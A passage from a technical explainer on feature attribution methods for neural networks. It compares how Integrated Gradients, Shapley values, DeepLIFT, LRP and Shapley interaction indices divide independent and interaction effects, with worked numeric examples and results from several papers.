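In the study room the scores are 5, 2 and 2, which sum to 9 instead of 5 because the interaction of 2 counts three times. In general, an interaction among k features counts k times, so the scores exceed the output if the interactions are positive and can fall short of it if they are negative. For (1 OR 1), the scores sum to less than the output. With a baseline of 0, OR is x₁ + x₂ − x₁·x₂, so each input has an independent effect of 1 and the pair has an interaction effect of −1. Each input therefore scores 1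 − 1 = 0.

In 2021, Deng and colleagues expanded the network around the input. In that expansion, masking one feature moves only that feature, so every term that contains another feature is zero. They therefore listed Occlusion-1 among the methods "without interaction". For x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), Occlusion-1 gives each feature a score of 1. That score is an independent effect in the 2021 expansion, but in the 2023 expansion it is an interaction effect given in full to both features. Whether a method ignores interactions or counts them too often can depend on the point around which one expands the network.

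Occlusion-patch divides an image into patches, masks a whole patch at once, and gives the full change in the output to each pixel in that patch. A pixel therefore receives the independent effects of all the pixels in its patch, along with every interaction that involves any of them. If the book and the desk in the study room formed one patch, each would get 5, because masking both lowers the score by 5. The desk's 5 would include the book's independent effect of 3, to which the desk contributes nothing.

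Prediction Difference replaces the masked feature i with many sampled values instead of one fixed value, and averages the resulting Occlusion-1 scores. The samples can come from the distribution of feature i given all the others. Each sample produces different effects, but the weights are the same as for Occlusion-1, so the final score is an average of weighted sums. To define these effects, Deng and colleagues need a baseline value for every feature, and they assume that all features share the sampled value. The method does not need this assumption because it masks only feature i. Changing the other features' baselines changes how the score is divided between the independent effect of i and its interactions, but not the score itself.

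The formulas for these masking methods don't depend on the Taylor expansion. With v({i}) − v(∅) in place of ψ(i) and the Harsanyi dividends in place of the interaction effects, the formulas hold for any network, including those with ReLU. The same is true of the Shapley value, but not of the gradient methods, which depend on exponents in the Taylor terms that can't be recovered from the dividends.

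### Integrated Gradients and Expected Gradients

Integrated Gradients avoids relying on the slope at a single point. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the derivative along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫ from 0 to 1 of ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point b + t·(x − b) dt.

We can find the weights by following a single Taylor term along this line. Let k be the term's total degree, κᵢ the power of feature i in it, and I its value at the input. At the end of the line, the derivative with respect to xᵢ times (xᵢ − bᵢ) is κᵢ·I. At a fraction t of the way, each of the k − 1 factors left in the derivative is multiplied by t, so the result is κᵢ·I·tᵏ⁻¹. The average of tᵏ⁻¹ between 0 and 1 is 1/k, so feature i receives the share κᵢ/k of the term.

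A term that contains only one feature has κᵢ = k and goes to that feature in full. The shares of any other term add up to 1, because the powers add up to k. With a baseline of zero, Gradient×Input would distribute k times the value of the same term, and averaging the gradient along the line divides that total by k.

Expected Gradients repeats the Integrated Gradients calculation for baselines drawn from a distribution, such as a normal distribution centred on the input, and averages the scores. The terms depend on the baseline, but each is split by the same rule. Suppose half of the baselines for the study room have no objects and the other half have a desk and a lamp but no book. Integrated Gradients gives the book 11/3 for the first kind and 5 for the second, so Expected Gradients gives it 13/3. The desk and the lamp get 1/3 each. The scores still sum to 5 because the output is 0 on both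 kinds of baseline.

### Equal shares and shares by power

The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients give the same scores in the study room when the baseline is zero, because each object has power 1 there. Deng and colleagues use the term x₁²·x₂·x₃² to show how the two methods differ. The term's total degree is 5, so Integrated Gradients gives the three features 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5 of the term's value. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/3, because masking any one of them removes the whole term, whatever that feature's power.

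The shares in Integrated Gradients depend on how each feature is measured. Suppose a dataset recorded u = x₁² instead of x₁, and the network were adjusted to produce the same outputs. The term x₁²·x₂·x₃² becomes u·x₂·x₃², and Integrated Gradients now splits it into 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The Shapley value still gives each feature a third, because it depends only on the outputs on masked inputs, which have not changed.

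Deng and colleagues give an example in their 2021 paper, with the function x₁·x₂² + x₁³·x₂ + x₁²·x₂·x₃², the input (10, 2, 1) and a baseline of zero. The output is 40 + 2,000 + 200 = 2,240.

| Method | x₁ = 10 | x₂ = 2 | x₃ = 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1,593.3 | 566.7 | 80 | 2,240 |
| Shapley value | 1,086.7 | 1,086.7 | 66.7 | 2,240 |

They suggest using Integrated Gradients when the features are sums of money that partners have invested, since whoever invests more should get more back. They suggest the Shapley value for neighbouring pixels, since a pixel shouldn't get more credit for being brighter. In 2023 they added that Integrated Gradients usually gives white pixels a larger share of an interaction.

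This reading confuses a feature's value with its power. In the term x₁·x₂², Integrated Gradients gives 13.3 to the first feature and 26.7 to the second, although the first feature's value is five times as large. The first feature still gets the larger total because its value of 10 makes x₁³·x₂, where its power is highest, by far the largest term. A large value therefore raises a feature's attribution only indirectly, by enlarging the terms in which the feature has a high power. If the baseline is black, a black pixel scores zero under either method, because every term that contains the pixel has the factor (xᵢ − bᵢ), which is zero.

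### Rules that pass scores backwards

The five remaining methods work through the network one layer at a time, as LRP-ε does. They divide each neuron's score among its inputs, and an input's score is the sum of the shares it receives from all the neurons it feeds. Deng and colleagues analyse a single such step, taking one neuron as the function to explain and its input values as the features.

A neuron that cubes the sum of its inputs is useful for comparing the rules, although real networks rarely use one. Let the three inputs be 2, 1 and −1, with no bias and a baseline of zero. The inputs sum to 2, so the output is 8. The independent effects are 8, 1 and −1. The interaction effects are 18 for the first two inputs, −6 for the first and third, 0 for the second and third, and −12 for all three. The independent and interaction effects together sum to the output of 8.

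Deep SHAP computes the Shapley value of each input to the neuron and divides the neuron's score in proportion to these values. The first input gets 8 + 18/2 − 6/2 − 12/3 = 10. The other two inputs get 6 and −8.

DeepLIFT Rescale compares each neuron's value with its value on the baseline. It divides the change in the neuron's output among its inputs in proportion to how much each one changed the sum inside the activation function. Here the inputs contribute 2/2, 1/2 and −1/2 of the sum, so they get attributions of 8, 4 and −4.

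For a single neuron, DeepLIFT Rescale gives the same attributions as Integrated Gradients. On the straight line from the baseline to the input, the derivative with respect to input i is the slope of the activation function times the weight of i. The slope at any given point is the same for all inputs, so after averaging, their attributions differ only in weight times distance moved, which is the quantity DeepLIFT Rescale uses. DeepLIFT Rescale therefore also divides each Taylor term among the inputs in proportion to their powers in that term.

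DeepLIFT RevealCancel separates the inputs that increase the sum from those that decrease it, so that cancellation between the two groups does not hide their effects. It treats the groups as two players and computes their Shapley values. In the example, the positive inputs sum to 3 and the negative input is −1. Adding the positive group first raises the output from 0 to 27, and adding it second raises the output from −1 to 8, an increase of 9. The positive group's Shapley value is the average of the two increases, 18, and the negative group's is −10. RevealCancel then applies the Rescale rule within each group, which gives 12 and 6 to the two positive inputs and −10 to the negative one.

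RevealCancel assigns an interaction within one group entirely to that group and splits an interaction involving both groups equally between them. It then divides each group's share among the variables involved, in proportion to their exponents. For a term proportional to x₁·x₂·x₃² in which only x₂ belongs to the negative group, it gives 1/6 to x₁, 1/2 to x₂ and 1/3 to x₃. The Shapley value would give each variable 1/3, while Integrated Gradients would give them 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, respectively.

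LRP-αβ also separates positive from negative inputs, but it fixes each group's share in advance. The positive group gets α times the neuron's score and the negative group gets β times the score, where α and β sum to 1 and β may be negative. The method then divides each group's amount among its inputs in proportion to their contributions to the sum. With α = 2 and β = −1, the groups in the example get 16 and −8, so the first two inputs receive 10.67 and 5.33, and the third receives −8.

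Deep Taylor is the special case of LRP-αβ with α = 1 and β = 0. It divides the whole 8 between the two positive inputs, as 5.33 and 2.67, and gives the negative input nothing. The negative input's independent effect of −1 is therefore assigned to the positive inputs in the ratio 2 to 1. LRP-αβ reassigns effects in the same way, from negative inputs to positive ones and, if β is not zero, from positive inputs to negative ones as well.

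The table lists the scores for the cubing neuron, with four of the other methods for comparison.

| Method | Input 2 | Input 1 | Input −1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 24 | 12 | −12 | 24 |
| Occlusion-1 | 8 | 7 | −19 | −4 |
| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT Rescale | 8 | 4 | −4 | 8 |
| Shapley value, Deep SHAP | 10 | 6 | −8 | 8 |
| DeepLIFT RevealCancel | 12 | 6 | −10 | 8 |
| Deep Taylor | 5.33 | 2.67 | 0 | 8 |
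| LRP-αβ (α = 2, β = −1) | 10.67 | 5.33 | −8 | 8 |

The scores in five of the seven rows sum to the output of 8, but the first input's score ranges from 5.33 to 12 across those five rows. The Gradient×Input scores sum to three times the output because every term has total degree 3.

### From one neuron to a whole network

The formulas for these five methods hold for a single step but not for a chain of steps. With input (1, 1, 1) and baseline zero, a single neuron that computes relu(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) outputs 1, and it would output 0 if any input were missing. Deep SHAP gives each input 1/3, which is also its Shapley value.

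A two-layer network can compute the same function for inputs that are zero or positive. One hidden neuron computes h₁ = relu(x₁ + x₂), another computes h₂ = relu(x₃), and the output is relu(h₁ + h₂ − 2). The function hasn't changed, so the Shapley values are still 1/3 each. Deep SHAP begins at the output, where h₁ and h₂ are both necessary and get 1/2 each. It then splits h₁'s half equally between x₁ and x₂ and gives h₂'s half to x₃, so the scores are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

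DeepLIFT Rescale and Integrated Gradients can give different scores for the same reason. Let h₁ = relu(x₁ − 1), h₂ = relu(x₂) and y = relu(h₁ + h₂ − 1), with input (2, 1) and baseline zero. Both hidden values rise from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT Rescale gives each input half of the output of 1. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the input, and the output starts to rise only in the last third of that line. In that stretch both derivatives are 1, but x₁ changes twice as much as x₂, so the scores are 2/3 and 1/3.

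For a deep network, the layer-wise formulas describe how each neuron's score is divided among its inputs. They don't determine on their own each pixel's share of an interaction between pixels, because that share also depends on how the network's computation is arranged.

### The weights side by side

The next table gives the weights for all fourteen methods. In it, κᵢ is the power of feature i in a term and k is the term's total degree. For the methods that separate positive and negative inputs, k* is the sum of the powers of the inputs in i's group. The last column shows what each formula applies to.

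| Method | Own independent effect | Interaction terms that contain i | Effects that do not involve i | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | first-degree term only | 0 | 0 | network, expanded at the input |
| LRP-ε | first-degree term only | 0 | 0 | ReLU network, expanded at the input |
| Grad-CAM | first-degree term only | 0 | 0 | linear stand-in for the upper layers |
| Occlusion-1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | network |
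| Occlusion-patch | 1 | 1 | 1 if the effect involves another pixel of the patch | network |
| Prediction Difference | 1 | 1 | 0 | network, averaged over baselines |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | κᵢ/k | 0 | network |
| Expected Gradients | 1 | κᵢ/k | 0 | network, averaged over baselines |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 ÷ number of features in the term | 0 | network |
| Deep SHAP | 1 | 1 ÷ number of features in the term | 0 | one layer |
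| DeepLIFT Rescale | 1 | κᵢ/k | 0 | one layer |
| DeepLIFT RevealCancel | 1 | κᵢ/k* within the group, half of that across groups | 0 | one layer |
| LRP-αβ, positive input | α | α·κᵢ/k* | α times i's part of the positive sum, for effects among negative inputs only | one layer |
| Deep Taylor, positive input | 1 | κᵢ/k* | i's part of the positive sum, for effects among negative inputs only | one layer |

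For a negative input, LRP-αβ uses β instead of α and swaps the two groups, while Deep Taylor gives a score of zero. Deng and colleagues then judge the methods by such differences, for instance by whether a method assigns a feature effects that the feature plays no part in.

### Checking the formulas on trained models

A proof about infinite series does not show how well a formula with a few terms matches the scores that software produces. Deng and colleagues tested this for seven of the methods, using two models trained on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. One model was a polynomial with terms of total degree 1 and 2, and the other was a three-layer network with sigmoid activations. They avoided ReLU because its gradients jump, which could have caused large measurement errors.

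For each image, they computed the scores twice, once with the original method and once from the Taylor terms and their weights. They measured the error as the length of the difference between the two score vectors, as a percentage of the length of the original vector, and averaged it over the images.

| Method | Polynomial | Sigmoid network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion-1 | 0 | 2.46% |
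| Occlusion-patch (2×2 pixels) | 0 | 2.36% |
| Prediction Difference | 0 | 2.69% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.12% | 0.82% |
| Expected Gradients | 0.16% | 0.90% |
| Shapley value | 0 | 1.18% |

The polynomial should produce no error, and Deng and colleagues attribute the small errors of the two path methods to numerical approximation of the integral. On the sigmoid network, no error exceeds 2.69 percent.

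These results are a weaker test than the small errors suggest. A network with hundreds of input pixels has far too many Taylor terms to compute, so the researchers kept only those of total degree 1 and 2. They also created the baseline by adding random noise to the image, which kept it close to the input. Each factor (xᵢ − bᵢ) is then small, and terms that multiply three or more such factors are smaller still. The good fit therefore shows that low-degree terms suffice near the input, but not whether they would suffice for a black or grey baseline that represents a missing feature and lies far from the input.

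The cut-off also removes the difference between Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value. The only interactions of total degree 2 are products of two features, each with power 1. Both rules split such a product equally between its two features, so their truncated formulas are identical. They split a term like x₁²·x₂ differently, but it has total degree 3 and is therefore excluded from the check.

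If the researchers used their own formula for Gradient×Input, its error on the sigmoid network had to be zero, because that formula, xᵢ times the derivative at the input, is also the definition of the method. First-degree terms computed at the noisy baseline would have left some error, even on the polynomial.

The check did not include Grad-CAM or any of the six methods that pass scores backwards. Deng and colleagues left out the six because these methods' formulas mainly describe the step from one layer to the next, whereas the experiment compared scores for input pixels.

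## Criteria for a fair division of effects

Each method can be written as a set of weights, and Deng and colleagues propose three principles for judging which weights are reasonable.

- Low approximation error: the scores should cover almost all of the Taylor terms and leave out only a negligible part of the output.
- No allocation to unrelated features: a feature's independent effect should go only to that feature, and an interaction effect only to the features that take part in it.
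- Complete allocation: the shares of each effect should add up to the whole effect.

In the study room, the book should therefore get its independent effect of 3, and the interaction effect of 2 should be divided among the book, the desk and the lamp.

| Principle | Methods that fail it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Low approximation error | Gradient×Input, LRP-ε, Grad-CAM | They use only first-degree terms |
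| No allocation to unrelated features | Occlusion-patch, LRP-αβ, Deep Taylor | Occlusion-patch gives every pixel the effects of its whole patch; the other two move effects between positive and negative inputs |
| Complete allocation | Occlusion-1, Occlusion-patch, Prediction Difference | They give the whole of an interaction to several features at once |

Six methods pass all three: the Shapley value, Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients, Deep SHAP, DeepLIFT Rescale and DeepLIFT RevealCancel.

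Deng and colleagues' third principle is that the shares of every Taylor term must add up to that term. Their verdicts don't quite follow from it. Gradient×Input gives no feature any part of an interaction, so its shares of an interaction term add up to zero, yet it passes. This makes sense only if the principle covers just the terms that a method uses. If the principle applied to all terms, it would already imply low approximation error, and the first principle would be redundant.

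For the methods that work layer by layer, satisfying a principle in every layer doesn't guarantee satisfying it in the whole network. Deep SHAP gave the function relu(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) scores of 1/3 each in a one-layer version and 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 in a two-layer version. Suppose a network outputs x₄ plus the one-layer version minus the two-layer version. When no input is negative, the two versions are equal, so the output is just x₄. With all four inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero, Deep SHAP gives 1 to x₄, but it also gives 1/12 each to x₁ and x₂ and −1/6 to x₃, although none of these three affects the output. It therefore breaks the second principle in this network despite satisfying it in every layer.

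### Comparison with infidelity and bounding boxes

Deng and colleagues also checked whether the methods that satisfy all three principles do well on two older measures. One of these, infidelity, measures how well the scores predict the effect of changing the input. If p is subtracted from the input x, the predicted drop in output is p₁a₁ + … + pₙaₙ and the actual drop is f(x) − f(x − p). Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two. They tested this by removing squares of pixels from MNIST digits, using two three-layer networks with sigmoid activations, one fully connected and one convolutional. The methods that satisfy all three principles usually had lower infidelity.

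The size of the removed area matters here, as the study room shows.

| Objects removed | Actual drop | Drop predicted by Occlusion-1 | Drop predicted by the Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| desk | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| desk, lamp | 2 | 4 | 1.33 |
| book, desk, lamp | 5 | 9 | 5 |

Occlusion-1 measures the effect of removing one object, so it is exact when only one disappears, but the Shapley value is closer to the true effect when several do. A test that removes whole squares of pixels therefore tends to give lower scores to methods that count the same interaction more than once, while a test that removed single pixels would rank Occlusion-1 first.

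The second measure, bounding-box accuracy, uses images in which people have drawn a box around the object. If the box contains m pixels, the accuracy is the fraction of the m highest-scoring pixels that lie inside it. The tests used VGG-16 and VGG-19, two convolutional networks, on ImageNet photographs whose box covered less than 33 percent of the image. Methods that satisfy all three principles did "a bit better on average". Deng and colleagues caution that human intuition about where the object is need not match the network's logic. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a correct explanation would score badly on this measure.

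They also say that satisfying the principles does not make an attribution method ideal, since there are many other ways to evaluate one.

### What the principles leave open

The three principles determine which variable gets each independent effect, but not how the variables in an interaction share its effect. In the study room example, a method could give the whole interaction of 2 to the lamp, for scores of 3, 0 and 2, and still satisfy the principles. It could even give 10 to the desk and −8 to the lamp, because the principles don't require the shares to be positive.

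Lundstrom and Razaviyayn examine this choice through their synergy functions, which are Harsanyi dividends written as functions of the input. For example, with a baseline of (0, 0), the function

f = 3x₁² + sin x₂ + 2x₁·x₂²

has the synergy functions 3x₁² for the first feature, sin x₂ for the second, and 2x₁·x₂² for the pair.

They prove that this is the only way to assign an interaction to every set of features under four conditions:

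- The interactions of all non-empty sets add up to the change in the output from the baseline to the input.
- A set has no interaction if it contains a feature on which the function never depends.
- A set has no interaction if the function stays constant while only the features in that set vary.
- Adding a function that has no interaction for a set leaves that set's interaction unchanged.

An attribution method must then distribute the synergy functions among single features. Linearity, completeness and the null feature axiom (which is related to the dummy axiom) limit how it can do this, much as the principles of Deng and colleagues do.

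For a method that uses only masked inputs, symmetry then requires the features in an interaction to share its effect equally, which gives the Shapley value. Gradient-based methods can distinguish between the features, because x₁ and x₂ play different roles in x₁²·x₂. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that, under a continuity condition, a gradient-based method's attributions for monomials (products of powers, such as x₁²·x₂) determine its attributions for every analytic function. Choosing such a method for these functions therefore amounts to choosing how to split monomials. Integrated Gradients assigns 2/3 of x₁²·x₂ to x₁ and 1/3 to x₂, but an equal split would also satisfy linearity, null feature and completeness.

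### Axioms that favour different methods

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn list more than a dozen further axioms from earlier work and note that no method satisfies all of them. Two of these axioms, proportionality and demand monotonicity, distinguish Integrated Gradients from the Shapley value.

Proportionality requires each score to be proportional to the input's value when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. For the neuron that cubed the sum of 2, 1 and −1, Integrated Gradients met this criterion with scores of 8, 4 and −4, but the Shapley value did not, giving 10, 6 and −8.

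Demand monotonicity requires that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it never lowers the feature's score. Integrated Gradients can violate this. Take min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zero and the input (1, 2). Along the straight line from the baseline, x₁ is always the smaller, so Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. If x₁ rises to 3, the output rises from 1 to 2, but x₂ is now the smaller, so x₂ scores 2 and the score of x₁ falls to 0. The Shapley value gives each input 1/2 before the change and 1 after it.

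Integrated Gradients can also be undefined. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn mention max(x₁, x₂), the larger of two inputs, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The two inputs are equal at every point on the line from baseline to input, and the function is not differentiable there. The Shapley value uses only the function's outputs on the four masked inputs and gives each feature 1/2.

Proportionality makes sense for dividing the cost of a shared purchase among people who bought different amounts of the same good, but the reason for applying it to pixels is less clear. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn conclude that people need to identify their goals and context before developing or choosing a method.

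### Tuning the shares to each input

Tang, Esnaola and colleagues (2025), in *TaylorPODA*, object to fixing the shares in advance at all. They argue that an equal split can be arbitrary and can rank the features wrongly for the input in question. Their method chooses the shares separately for each input, subject to three postulates called precision, federation and zero-discrepancy. Precision and federation keep independent and interaction effects with the features that produce them, and zero-discrepancy is another name for completeness. The Shapley value satisfies all three. TaylorPODA adds a property called adaptation, which lets the shares vary with the goal. Its score for feature i is

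aᵢ = f(x) − f(x with feature i masked) − Σ over all S that contain i, with |S| ≥ 2, of (1 − ξ(i, S)) · H(S).

The first two terms are the Occlusion-1 score, which includes every interaction of i in full. The sum subtracts the parts of those interactions that belong to the other members. The share ξ(i, S) lies between 0 and 1, and the shares within each set add to 1. Setting every share to 1/|S| gives the Shapley value. The formula needs only outputs on masked inputs, so it also works for models without derivatives.

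Tang and colleagues choose the shares by minimising the area under the prediction recovery error curve (AUP). To compute it, they rank the features by the absolute size of their scores and reveal them one at a time, starting with the largest. At each step they estimate the model's output from the features revealed so far and record how far it is from the actual output. AUP is the sum of these errors. They draw many random sets of shares and keep the one with the lowest AUP.

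TaylorPODA was compared with several other methods on six tabular datasets, using small networks with smooth activations and 100 test samples per dataset. One of these methods, WeightedSHAP, changes the weights of the marginal contributions and also aims for a low AUP, but its scores need not add up to the output. The table gives the average AUP, and lower is better.

| Dataset | Occlusion-1 | SHAP | WeightedSHAP | TaylorPODA |
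|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.672 | 0.874 | 0.519 | 0.601 |
| Rice | 0.595 | 0.668 | 0.470 | 0.493 |
| Titanic | 0.530 | 0.516 | 0.392 | 0.444 |
| Abalone | 0.152 | 0.161 | 0.104 | 0.092 |
| California | 0.171 | 0.186 | 0.133 | 0.154 |
| Concrete | 0.373 | 0.274 | 0.226 | 0.221 |

TaylorPODA had a lower AUP than SHAP on all six datasets, although the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap for Titanic and California. WeightedSHAP had an even lower AUP on four of the six. Both methods are tuned to lower AUP, so this result is expected, and Tang and colleagues report two further measures. On the concrete dataset, the mean squared error of predictions from partly revealed inputs was 0.0019 for TaylorPODA and 0.0025 for SHAP. On the three classification datasets, every method scored above 0.94 out of 1 on the corresponding measure, so it does little to distinguish them.

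All three measures depend only on the order of the features, so they can't show whether the sizes of the scores are right. In the study room, with absent objects set to zero, AUP is lowest whenever the book comes first. The book's score is at least 3 and no other object can get more than 2, so every permitted split has this same AUP. A random search would pick by chance between scores of 4.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for the book, desk and lamp and scores of 3.1, 1.8 and 0.1. The second set gives the desk 18 times the lamp's score, although the two objects play the same part in the function.

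The tuned shares also depend on the target, so minimising infidelity instead of AUP could give different scores for the same network and input. Tang and colleagues present this flexibility as an advantage, since nobody knows the true explanation of an opaque model and users have different tasks. But the scores then describe the network only in relation to the task, and a user who wants the best order of features could search for it directly.

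### What a uniqueness proof establishes

A uniqueness proof shows that anyone who accepts a list of axioms must also accept a particular rule. This is useful when people agree on the axioms but disagree about the rule. The proof does not show that the axioms suit what people want the scores for, or that the scores will help them.

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested the second point. They compared eight versions of the Shapley value that use Shapley's formula but represent absent features differently. Thirty-seven participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews with the help of a model's prediction. Only the scores on the display differed between versions, and in a control condition participants saw no explanation.

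None of the eight versions improved the participants' performance, but explanations consistently made them more confident. Standard measures of explanation quality, such as faithfulness and sparsity, also poorly predicted how clear people found an explanation. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk that explanations encourage people to trust a model without helping them judge it. The results show that scores can satisfy Shapley's axioms without improving decisions, though they bear only indirectly on deep networks because the models tested were logistic regressions and ensembles of decision trees.

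### An impossibility result for complete and linear methods

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a sufficiently rich class of models, attribution methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model would behave if a feature changed. These methods include the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients.

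Suppose a model has a single feature, with baseline 0 and input 1. The functions f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x² both equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness forces a score of 1 for each. But their slopes at the input are 1 and −1, so a small further increase in x raises f and lowers g. A user therefore cannot tell from the score whether increasing the feature will raise or lower the output. The argument extends to sums of such functions, one for each feature, because linearity and the dummy axiom fix each feature's score separately.

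Gradient×Input gives 1 for f and −1 for g, so it gets both directions right, but it fails the first principle of Deng and colleagues. The evaluation of a method therefore depends greatly on the question being asked.

One reply is that a complete method only divides the difference between the model's outputs on the input and the baseline, and 1 is the correct answer for both functions. A second reply is that the theorem allows the model to vary freely between baseline and input. If the model is nearly linear over that range, or the baseline is very close to the input, the score does reveal the slope. Both replies are sound, but they don't help a loan applicant who takes a positive score for income to mean that earning more would improve her chances. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then running the model on inputs relevant to it. For the applicant, that means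 entering a higher income and looking at the output.

### The logic-based criticism

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang criticise Shapley scores on logical grounds in *Explainability Is Not a Game* (2024). They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values alone guarantee the prediction. They found classifiers for which Shapley scores rank irrelevant features above relevant ones.

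A function of two binary features shows the problem. Let f(1, 0) = f(1, 1) = 1, f(0, 0) = 4 and f(0, 1) = 0, and take the input (1, 1). Fixing the first feature at 1 guarantees the output of 1. The second feature is irrelevant, because fixing it at 1 doesn't determine the output, and its value makes no difference once the first is fixed at 1.

Suppose we represent an absent feature by averaging the output over the feature's two values, 0 and 1. The value function is then v(∅) = 1.5, v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 0.5 and v({1,2}) = 1. The first feature guarantees the output, but it lowers the average by 0.5 if it enters first and raises it by 0.5 if it enters second, so its Shapley value is 0. The second feature is irrelevant, but it lowers the average by 1 if it enters first and changes nothing if it enters second, so its Shapley value is −0.5.

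Defenders of the Shapley value can answer that −0.5 is a correct average. If the first feature is unknown, learning that the second is 1 lowers the expected output from 1.5 to 0.5. The score measures average changes and is not meant to show what guarantees a prediction.

Huang and Marques-Silva later moderated their position. In *On Correcting SHAP Scores* (2024), written with Olivier Létoffé, they trace the misleading scores to the value function rather than to Shapley's formula, and they propose other value functions. If we set v(S) to 1 when the features in S guarantee the prediction and to 0 otherwise, the first feature in the example gets 1 and the second gets 0. For a deep network, however, checking a guarantee is computationally hard because it means ruling out exceptions among all possible values of the absent features. A single exception also breaks the guarantee, even if that input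 would never occur in practice.

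## Assigning credit to groups of features

The Shapley value divides each interaction among the features that take part in it, so a feature's score doesn't show which interactions it came from. For example, two inputs might both be 1, with a baseline of 0. If a network computes their AND, neither input alone changes the output, but together they raise it from 0 to 1. If it computes their OR, either input alone raises the output to 1, and adding the other has no further effect. The Shapley value gives each input 1/2 in both networks, so the scores don't distinguish the two kinds of interaction.

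### The second difference

To tell the two networks apart, one can ask how much the presence of feature j changes the marginal contribution of feature i. If the features in T are already present, the answer is the discrete second difference

Δ_{ij} v(T) = v(T ∪ {i,j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

When T is empty, this is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the AND and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the OR. As with dividends, a positive value means the features reinforce each other, and a negative value means they are redundant. For a larger set S, the same kind of alternating sum gives Δ_S v(T), which is the Harsanyi dividend of S when the features in T are always present.

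The second difference depends on the context T. In the study room, the second difference for the desk and the lamp is 0 without a book and 2 with one. An interaction index combines the differences from all contexts into one score for each set of up to k features. Linearity, dummy, symmetry and efficiency extend naturally from features to sets, but *Faith-Shap* stresses that they no longer determine a single index when k is above 1. Each index therefore needs a further requirement, and some also do not satisfy efficiency.

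### The Shapley interaction index

Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens defined the Shapley interaction index in 1999. It fuses the features in S into one player, lets all players enter in random order, and averages Δ_S over the sets of features that precede the fused player:

I(S) = Σ over all T ⊆ N∖S of ( |T|! · (n − |S| − |T|)! / (n − |S| + 1)! ) · Δ_S v(T).

In terms of dividends, this is

I(S) = Σ over all T ⊇ S of H(T) / (|T| − |S| + 1),

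because the dividend of T counts only if the fused player arrives after all the other members of T.

For a pair in the study room, each of the two contexts has a weight of 1/2. The second difference is 0 when the third object is absent and 2 when it is present, so every pair gets 1. The dividend formula gives the same value, 2/(3 − 2 + 1) = 1.

This index is based on the recursive axiom, which requires the score for a pair of features i and j to equal the Shapley value of i when j is always present, minus the Shapley value of i when j is always absent. If the lamp is always present, the desk adds 0 when it comes before the book and 2 when it comes after, so its Shapley value is 1. Without the lamp, the desk's Shapley value is 0, so the difference is again 1.

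For single features, the index equals the Shapley value. The scores of the three objects therefore already sum to the full output of 5, and the pair scores add another 3. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that this excess grows with the number of interacting features. For a product of n features that are all 1, the pair scores sum to n/2, although the output is 1.

Subtracting half the sum of a feature's pair scores from its Shapley value restores completeness for pairs. The book then gets 11/3 − 1 = 8/3, and the desk and the lamp each get 2/3 − 1 = −1/3. Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg's n-Shapley values extend this correction to larger sets, where n is the maximum set size. When n equals the number of features, these values are the dividends.

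### The Shapley-Taylor index

Dhamdhere and colleagues keep completeness and give up the recursive axiom. In their index, a set smaller than k gets its own dividend and nothing else. A set of size k gets

I(S) = (k/n) · Σ over all T ⊆ N∖S of Δ_S v(T) / C(n − 1, |T|),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The dividend form is shorter:

I(S) = Σ over all T ⊇ S of H(T) / C(|T|, k).

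The Shapley-Taylor interaction index adds features one at a time in random order, without merging any of them into a single feature. In each ordering, an interaction among more than k features is credited in full to the group formed by the last k of its members to arrive. Every group of k members is equally likely to arrive last, so averaging over orderings divides the interaction equally among these groups. With k = 1, the last member to arrive gets all the credit in each ordering, and the average is the Shapley value.

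With k = 2 in the study room, the book gets its dividend of 3, and the desk and the lamp get 0. Each pair gets 2/C(3, 2) = 2/3. The longer formula gives the same score, (2/3)·(0/1 + 2/2) = 2/3. The scores sum to 3 + 3·(2/3) = 5.

The distinguishing requirement is the interaction distribution axiom, under which a set of fewer than k features gets no part of an interaction among a larger set. The book's 3 is therefore only its independent effect. The pair scores, however, mix pairwise effects with all the larger interactions. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge this and note that raising k reduces the mixing but makes the explanation longer.

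### The Faithful Shapley index

*Faith-Shap* starts from the fact that Shapley values are also the solution of a regression problem. Among all scores that match the output exactly on the baseline and the full input, they come closest to predicting v(S) by adding up the scores of the features in S. The Faithful Shapley index extends this to sets. It chooses scores E(T), for sets of up to k features, that minimise

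Σ over all S of μ(S) · ( v(S) − Σ over all T ⊆ S with |T| ≤ k of E(T) )²,

again with an exact match on the baseline and the full input. The weight μ(S) is proportional to (n − 1) / ( C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ). In terms of dividends, the solution is

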